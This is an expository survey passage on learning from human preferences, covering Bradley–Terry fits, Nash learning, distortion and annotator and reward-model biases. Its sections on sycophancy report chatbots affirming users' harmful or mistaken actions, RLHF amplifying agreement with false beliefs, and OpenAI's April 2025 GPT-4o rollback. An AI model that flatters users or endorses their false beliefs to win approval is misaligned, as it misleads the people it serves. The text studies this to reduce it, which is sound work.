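Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, including who gave the answer and which instructions they were following. They prove that if annotators compare every pair equally often and the data are unlimited, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda count, the average chance that an option beats the others. This matches the earlier observation that the fit depends only on each option's total wins. The term "Borda count" comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

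In one of their examples, people have the following utilities for three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But B wins more comparisons overall because 90% of people prefer it to C, so B gets the highest fitted utility, about 1.17, compared with 1.03 for A and 0 for C. If the developer had left C out, A would have come first.

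People can also benefit from lying. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's share of wins would fall to 35% and A would come first.

In general, no method can recover average utility from these comparisons if people always choose what they prefer. Suppose half of a population gets 3 more units of utility from B than from A, and the other half gets 1 less. In a second population, half gets 1 more unit from B and the other half gets 3 less. Both populations split evenly between A and B, but B is better on average in the first and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit does rank the options correctly if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option.

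Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of utilities for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean and a variance, and a large variance suggests that people judge the answer differently. They tested it on Anthropic comparisons in which some labels marked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each label used. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden context.

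The researchers then scored each answer by the value that only 1% of its distribution falls below. An answer that did very badly in some of the labels would therefore get a low score. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. This cautious scoring reduced that to 20% or 13%, depending on the version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about 2 percentage points.

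Caution works less well when people merely have different tastes. In the three-option example, the lowest utilities are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Cautious scoring would therefore pick C, even though C has the lowest average utility.

### Condorcet cycles and Nash learning

Three voters with transitive rankings are enough to produce a cycle in majority votes:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C |
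| Ben | B, C, A |
| Charlie | C, A, B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. As with the adviser's three rankings on different days, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same utility.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can agree with every majority preference only if there are no cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also show that if at least three people rank the answers and their rankings vary randomly, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. That cycle may involve only bad answers that nobody would want to use, so it matters more whether there is one answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. With three people, the chance of this is roughly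 inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so it is about a tenth as likely with 100 times as many answers. Real people's rankings are less random than this, since they often agree that an answer is bad.

Nash learning from human feedback does without a single score for each answer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model that reads two answers together and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy, here a probability for each possible answer, that no other policy beats more than half the time:

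π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two language models compete to write the preferred answer, meaning that neither model could do better by changing only its own policy. With the three voters above, each model writes each answer a third of the time at equilibrium, as in rock, paper, scissors.

In Munos and colleagues' example, each of three types of people firmly prefers one answer in one pair and is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. Together, these preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a language model at the equilibrium writes the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A reward model scores one answer slightly higher than the others, so training without a penalty would make the language model write only that answer, and a small change in the population could switch it to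 another. The usual penalty makes this difference less extreme. With λ at 10 and an original model that writes the answers equally often, ideal RLHF training would make the model write them about 45%, 23% and 32% of the time, in the same order.

Nash learning doesn't protect every minority. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, it mixes answers exactly when no answer wins a majority against each of the others. In the example with 60 and 40 people, the 60 prefer A, so it would write A every time, however much the 40 stood to lose.

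Finding the equilibrium is also harder than maximising a score. Some algorithms guarantee only that the average of all the policies from training approaches the equilibrium, and storing all those policies would be impractical for a large language model. Munos and colleagues' method and a later one in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) have proofs that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

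### How far training can fall short of average utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, divide the highest average utility a policy could achieve by the average utility that a training method achieves. They call the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations the method's distortion. Their analysis puts everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, gives everyone the same β and allows unlimited comparisons. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

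(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

Nash learning achieves this figure. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that it still does so with the usual penalty, as long as we compare it with policies that stay at least as close to the original model. For RLHF without a penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most the square of this figure:

| β | Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
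|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

They also show that for large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice that of Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

Some loss is unavoidable because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Suppose β is 5, and 2.5% of people give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The rest give A 0 and every other answer 0.01. Each person in the minority cares 100 times as much as each person in the majority, but shifts the vote only about 39 times as much. A therefore ties with every other answer, although its average utility is 2.5 times as high. If there are many answers, a training method can find A only by luck.

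When training limits how far the model can move from the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, annotators compare nearly everything with a popular answer, C, which the original model almost never writes. Most people prefer A to B, but a tiny minority loves B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does and gets a higher score than A. The trained model can't move far enough to write C, so it chooses B over A, even though A would win a direct comparison.

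This example requires annotators to judge answers very different from those the original model usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do as badly when annotators compare answers from the original model, which would be closer to common practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a more general difficulty with applying voting theory to chatbots. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot has a vast number of possible answers and changes as developers collect more data.

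The analysis also applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. The site has ranked chatbots by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, so the top chatbot may not be the one that gives users the highest average utility, and the ranking can depend on which chatbots the site pairs most often.

### Who disagrees, and who gets asked

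Annotators often disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels in Anthropic's data 63% of the time when both used the same criterion. They describe this as similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. Some of the disagreement may come from individual people answering inconsistently.

But in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Michael Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they studied to causes such as unclear requests and different tastes in style. They also found that ordinary reward models failed to distinguish answers everyone preferred from answers only a majority preferred.

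To study such differences, researchers need to know who gave each answer. The ratings in PRISM, which Ghafouri and colleagues checked for inconsistency, come from 1,500 people in 75 countries who first completed a survey about themselves. In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues released Community Alignment, which contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. They found that recruiting varied annotators isn't enough if the responses being compared all resemble one another, because people then can't express their different preferences. They therefore generated more varied responses.

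The choice of annotators can reverse the result. If the developer in the opening example had recruited 45 people who prefer A and 55 who prefer B, the same training would have made B about 7 times as likely as A, instead of making A 58 times as likely as B. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little reading, but some students may not find out how they could afford university.

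Recruiting annotators in proportion to the chatbot's users wouldn't solve this, because low-income students would still be a minority. It also wouldn't remove a bias that most annotators share.

### A reward for each person

A chatbot with some information about its users can give them different answers. Suppose half of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half the reverse. Any fixed mixture of A and B has an average utility of 0.5, but giving each person their favourite raises it to 1. This doesn't help when everyone must receive the same answer, as with a public summary of a debate.

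Learning a separate utility for each person requires many comparisons. If someone chooses between short and detailed answers ten times, the standard error of the share of detailed answers can be as large as 16 percentage points. Most methods therefore also use data from other people's choices.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a model on many people's comparisons and then give it a few from someone new. The model predicts that person's next choice without retraining. They assume that people judge answers by the same features, such as length or formality, but weight those features differently.

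They prove that a simple version of this model remains biased for some people even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose the two answers in each comparison always differ by one unit of a single feature. Count a choice as +1 if the person picks the answer with more of the feature and −1 otherwise. A person who gives the feature a weight of 1 has an average choice of 0.46. A second person, whose weight is 4, has an average of 0.96, only about twice as high. A model that learned to estimate weights by multiplying this average by a constant, and was right for the first person, would estimate the second person's weight as 2.1. It would predict that she picks the answer with more of the feature 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

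Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, because quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences. They prove that this removes the bias under their assumptions, and report better predictions on simulated and real human decisions. But response times may be harder to interpret for chatbot answers, since people also take longer to read long texts. Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from binary choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a one-layer model with a restricted structure. If the features are known and vary enough, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to enough of one person's choices would recover the weight she gives each feature.

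A less demanding approach is to learn what groups of users want. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that the developer defines in advance. The method uses one comparison from each user, and a user can belong to several groups, such as an age group and a profession. With enough data from each group, it gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

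They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, the best single policy would have given 1.28 times the average utility that ordinary Nash learning gave. Their method reduced this ratio to 1.08. The method works best when a group's members share a favourite. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst-case guarantee is no better than when everyone gets the same policy.

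## How biased labels produce biased reward models

When most annotators favour the same irrelevant feature of an answer, their errors don't cancel out as random ones do. We can look for this bias in the labels, in the reward model's scores and in what the trained system writes, and it may be much larger in the system's writing than in the labels.

### What annotators favour

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection used to train many of the best open reward models. Annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. With β at 1, these percentages correspond to utility differences of 0.64 and 0.18. Prasann Singhal and colleagues had earlier found that an answer's length correlated with its chance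 of being preferred.

These figures don't prove that annotators were biased. Annotators may prefer a long answer because it covers more, and a writer who makes a list may also have thought harder about the question.

The evidence on agreement is a little stronger. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose in Anthropic's data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that this held after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. People also sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, which suggests that confident writing can influence their choices too. The evidence about confidence is less direct, since Tripathi and colleagues'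 result on assertive rewrites came from language models acting as judges.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms what the user has done or plans to do. They gave 11 leading models three sets of prompts. The first contained general requests for advice. The second contained posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and included only cases where the forum had judged that they were. The third described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

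| Prompts | People affirmed the action | Models affirmed the action |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Quarrels judged to be the user's fault | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful acts | – | 47% |

Their main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to mean percentage points, because the figures they report for the three sets are 48, 51 and 47, which average about 49. The 87% in the table assumes the same reading. The rates exclude replies that neither clearly affirmed the action nor clearly declined to. For a typical model, that left only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts.

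The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns, and the chatbot either took their side or disapproved. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after affirming replies than after disapproving ones.

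| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly affected these ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been affirmed.

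Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to go back to their source. A company that trained a model on those ratings would have rewarded the replies that made people less likely to apologise.

These experiments included no neutral reply, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The experiments measured people's intentions after one conversation, which may differ from what they did later. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody had to choose between them.

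Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is sure to share any misconception in it. They haven't tested this. Paid annotators usually judge replies to someone else's prompt, and may care less about being affirmed. If the conjecture is right, a thumbs-up from a chatbot's user is a riskier label than a comparison by someone who didn't write the prompt.

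### From labels to scores

To find out whether a feature affects the score by itself, Bharadwaj and colleagues varied five features one at a time, using 100 questions for each: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people compared the versions. The researchers also tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data and three general language models acting as judges.

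On average, the reward models' scores conflicted with the majority choice of the three people in 39.4% of pairs. The models scored lists higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred lists about as often, and the scores conflicted with their choices in only 12.6% of these pairs. The models scored padded answers higher in 60.1% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they did worse than chance, with scores that conflicted with people's choices more than half the time.

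Some disagreement is unavoidable with so few judges. If each judge has a 70% chance of picking the version that most people prefer, a majority of three judges will pick it 78% of the time. A reward model that always identified the more popular version would still disagree with the majority of judges on 22% of pairs.

A reward model can also turn people's slight preference into a consistent one, even when it fits their choices correctly. Suppose people choose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when nothing else differs. A correctly fitted model scores that answer 0.18 higher in every such pair, so it always ranks that answer first. But this doesn't explain the results for jargon and vagueness, because the reward models often favoured the version that people liked less. Across all five features, having more of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36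 with a reward model's choices.

For flattery, by contrast, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models favoured it no more often than people did. The language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, so replacing human annotators with AI judges could make a flattery bias worse.

This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' findings. The people judging the flattery saw remarks such as praise for an insightful question that they hadn't asked. Someone can find such praise tiresome and still enjoy hearing that she was right about a quarrel.

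Bharadwaj and colleagues address this bias by adding training pairs in which the feature loses. For example, they take a comparison in which neither answer has much jargon and ask GPT-4o to add jargon to the losing answer. The original winner should still win, so nobody needs to label the new pair. They then train the reward model further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons.

Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons where only one answer has jargon, the answer with jargon wins 544. If we add 88 comparisons in which the answer with jargon loses, it wins 544 out of 1,088, which is half, so jargon no longer predicts the winner. For lists, which win 655 out of 1,000, we would need to add 310 comparisons.

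The table shows how the remedy changed the reward models' disagreement with people:

| Feature | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The average fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. But the remedy made things worse for the two features that the reward models hadn't overvalued. People do like lists, so training a reward model to mark lists down moved it away from human preferences. A developer should therefore compare the reward model with people before deciding which features to penalise. The tests covered only single questions in English, and RewardBench results are weak evidence of how a chatbot trained with the corrected scores would behave.

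### Leanings from the pretrained model

These errors may also come from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Developers make a reward model from a copy of a language model that has already been through this stage. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that some features were more common in winning answers and that reward models favoured those features, but they didn't separate the effect of the labels from that of pretraining.

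Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, did separate them. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had a reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

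The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Gemma did. The Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The original Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, before anyone had trained them on preferences.

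They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. A pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap. However, their training method deliberately preserved some of the original models' abilities, and may have preserved their leanings too.

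This can happen because comparisons determine a difference in score only when annotators' choices bear on it. If few comparisons help to rank love against freedom, two reward models can fit the data equally well and still rank those words differently, depending on what each model learned in pretraining. A chatbot could acquire the leaning both from the reward model and from its own pretrained version, since training usually penalizes it for moving far from that version.

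Neither word is a wrong answer, and one-word replies are a narrow test. Still, the experiment shows that two developers can get different rewards from the same labels, so biased scores don't prove that the annotators were biased. For instance, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that reward models ranked the opinions of people with incomes below $30,000 systematically better than those of some religious groups. That difference could have come from the labels, pretraining or both.

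### When training amplifies a bias

Shapira and colleagues work out when training on a given reward makes a behaviour more common. Let g be a number that measures the behaviour in an answer, such as 1 if the answer endorses a false belief in the prompt and 0 if it corrects it. For ideal training with optimisation strength λ,

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(λr)) / Z

Here r is the reward and Z is the average of exp(λr). (Shapira and colleagues write β for λ.) The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with a high g also tend to have a high exp(λr). We calculate the average and the covariance over the answers that the original model would write to the prompt. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the original model's high-reward answers show more of it than its other answers do, with the highest rewards counting most.

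When every answer either agrees or corrects, this becomes

change in the agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of answers that agreed before training, m₁ is the average of exp(λr) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among the correcting ones.

Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time. With β at 1, the agreeing answer's fitted reward is higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. If we assume for simplicity that all agreeing answers score alike and all correcting answers score alike, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20λ), which is about 2.7 when λ is 5 and 7.4 when λ is 10.

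| Agreement before training | After, λ = 5 | After, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% |

A bias that annotators might not notice in themselves can thus make a system that agreed with a false belief half the time agree with it almost nine times out of ten. A system that rarely agreed is much safer, because p(1 − p) is small. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident of the facts regardless of what the user thinks will hardly be affected. In the bottom row, though, agreement still becomes seven times as common when λ is 10.

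The simplifying assumption matters most when λ is large. Suppose the original model agrees half the time and all agreeing answers score 0.2. Of the correcting answers, the best 1% score 1 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so weak training increases agreement, to 58% when λ is 2. But as λ rises, exp(λr) grows fastest for the best correcting answers, so agreement falls to 52% when λ is 5 and 3% when λ is 10. A few unusually persuasive agreeing answers could have the opposite effect. The gap in average reward therefore predicts the direction of change reliably only when training is weak.

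### From annotators' choices to the gap

In the example, every pair had the same 55% chance. In general, some agreeing answers will be more popular than others. Shapira and colleagues measure the annotators' bias for a prompt by

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where P is the chance that annotators choose the agreeing one. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, B equals the average gap in reward between the two kinds of answer, so weak training increases agreement whenever B is positive.

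B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat correcting answers 55% of the time, but the other 5% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 52% of comparisons overall, yet B is −0.04 because the heavy defeats outweigh the narrow wins.

When people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, B can be positive while the fitted gap is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can't happen if

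B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the model's average error in predicting the choices, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and B is 0.20, the average error must be below 1.8 percentage points. Annotators' choices would have to fit the model very closely to meet this condition. The Bradley–Terry fit with wins of 70, 70 and 50, for example, was off by 13 points on every pair.

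The researchers tested how often the gap favours agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says she thinks it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

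This also means the reward favoured correction on most prompts. In a second test, the researchers drew several answers from another language model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others.

The second test used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to select the answers, so a pattern like this was likely. It does show that the gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain, because answers written under the two sets of instructions may differ in length or warmth as well as in agreement, and those differences may have affected the reward models' scores. The reward models were fairly small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Nobody measured the annotators' bias on these prompts, so the link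 from labels to reward depends on the proof.

### The agreement penalty

If we can recognise agreeing answers during training, we can reduce their reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that stops training from making agreement with a false belief more common than it was in the original model. They show that we should subtract

c = (1/λ) ln(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of every agreeing answer to such a prompt, or nothing if c is negative. Among all policies that meet this condition, the result is the one closest to ordinary RLHF, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the 55% example, c is 0.20, which cancels the gap, and the system goes on agreeing half the time.

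The penalty therefore prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what was already there. Calculating c for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so the researchers derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version limits the average rate of agreement across those prompts, so agreement may still rise on some of them.

The hard part is detecting agreement, because a chatbot can endorse a belief by leaving things out, and someone has to know which beliefs are false. Suppose λ is 10 and the detector misses one agreeing answer in five. The missed answers keep their extra 0.20 of reward, and training makes them 7.4 times as likely relative to everything else. Agreement still rises from 50% to 70%, and most of the agreeing answers are now ones the detector misses.

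Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but did not test it. They cite a 2024 study in which Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy when they selected the highest-scoring of several answers. It is still unclear whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

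In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it was too sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong and changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a longer explanation on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

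OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

This fits Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side. The users who gave thumbs ratings were also judging answers to their own prompts, which is when Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part. It published no figures for how much sycophancy the update added, and no experiment removing one change at a time. So we don't know whether the thumbs ratings alone would have caused the problem,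 or how large their bias was.

There is better evidence about why OpenAI's checks failed. Before the release, the company tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive results from users. A trial that measures whether users like the answers can't show whether they like them for the wrong reasons. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and would be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials went well.

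### Sycophancy before preference training

Chatbots can also become sycophantic before anyone trains them on comparisons. Between pretraining and RLHF, developers usually train a model to imitate examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of models on three benchmarks and found that the models' sycophancy scores after this stage were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training, and about the same on average.

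Earlier results on sycophancy conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a 2023 study that found sycophancy in pretrained models and a later attempt that failed to find it in OpenAI's pretrained models. One team found that larger models were more sycophantic. Another team compared 17 models and found that larger ones were more resistant, and that alignment training made models more sycophantic. In Shapira and colleagues' own test, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before.

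Some of these results may be compatible, because an average can hide changes in both directions. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes half the time before RLHF, and the reward favours agreement by 0.20 on 35% of prompts and correction by 0.20 on the rest. With λ = 5, agreement rises to 73% on the first group and falls to 27% on the second, so the overall rate drops from 50% to 43%. A benchmark that reported only this average would show an improvement, although the model had become much more sycophantic on about a third of the prompts.

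Human preferences could also influence the model during supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI says that people or existing models write the example answers for this stage. If those people tend to side with the user, or the existing models learned to do so from earlier comparisons, the new model will learn to do the same by imitating their answers. Correcting the comparisons would then not remove that source of sycophancy.

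## Deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences to follow

Office workers in Amsterdam planned to eat fruit and then took a Mars bar. These choices conflict, but the data don't show whether either was a mistake. Someone who thinks people worry too much about their diets could call the plan the mistake, rather than the Mars bar. To call either choice biased, we need a standard for what the person should have chosen.

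Suppose Ana scrolls through a social media app for two hours and then says she wishes she hadn't. A recommender that learns from her behaviour will treat the two hours as a success, while one that learns from what she says will treat them as a failure.

### Why more engagement can mean less welfare

Platforms usually learn what users want from engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a host who refills a bowl of chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or he may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

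Their model gives Ana an impulsive self and a reflective self. She sees one post after another. After each post, there is a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next, whatever her reflective self thinks. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each post at first, but after each one there is a probability of 1 − q that it has had enough, and further posts are then worth nothing to it. Every post also costs W, the value of what she could be doing instead. This gives

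expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts she wants and the second covers those she sees after she would like to stop. Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if expected welfare is negative.

Suppose each post takes a minute, v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.975, so that Ana wants to see 40 posts on average:

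| p | Minutes wanted | Minutes unwanted | Total | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.975 | 40 | 39 | 79 | 41 |
| 0.9875 | 40 | 79 | 119 | 1 |
| 0.99 | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If the platform chose posts with a higher and higher p, Ana's sessions would get longer until she suddenly quit. But sessions can also get longer because the posts are better. If p were 0 and Ana wanted to see 119 posts, she would stay for the same 119 minutes as in the third row, but her welfare would be 238 instead of 1. The platform can't use the length of her sessions to tell these cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make users better off, so even a well-meaning platform has this problem.

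Engagement can also be misleading when impulse plays no part. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when one short video would have told her what she needed. Posts that appeal to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection, so a platform that removed all of them could make people worse off.

Based on the model, a platform can learn more by asking people how satisfied they were and comparing the answers with the length of their sessions. With the numbers in the third row, average welfare rises with session length up to about 80 minutes and then falls. The platform can also suggest a break and see how many people leave, check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer, or ask people how long they had wanted to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the time people regret, because that time is zero when nobody uses the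 app.

Ana's statement that she wishes she hadn't is also ambiguous, because she could regret opening the app at all or only staying so long. In the third row, she would prefer to have left 79 minutes earlier, but opening the app was still worthwhile on average. A single survey question about whether she regrets her evening won't distinguish the two.

Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as Ana's actual ones, and their welfare formula counts nothing else. Their model doesn't show that those preferences should take priority. If the formula also counted the impulsive self's pleasure, the third row might look much better.

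### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter, now called X. They recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 completed surveys.

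For one question, respondents said whether they wanted to see tweets like the one shown when they used Twitter. In the table, "no" counts as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1.

| | Most recent tweets | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to see it, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Wanted to see it, political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Expressed hostility to the opposing political side | 8.5% | 11.6% |

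Twitter's algorithm chose tweets that people liked very slightly more overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than the recent ones. The tweets it chose also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and left readers with a worse opinion of the opposing side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

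These differences are modest. People mostly said they wanted the tweets they were shown, and even the political tweets chosen by the algorithm scored about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes". The sample was also younger than Twitter's users overall and included more Democrats.

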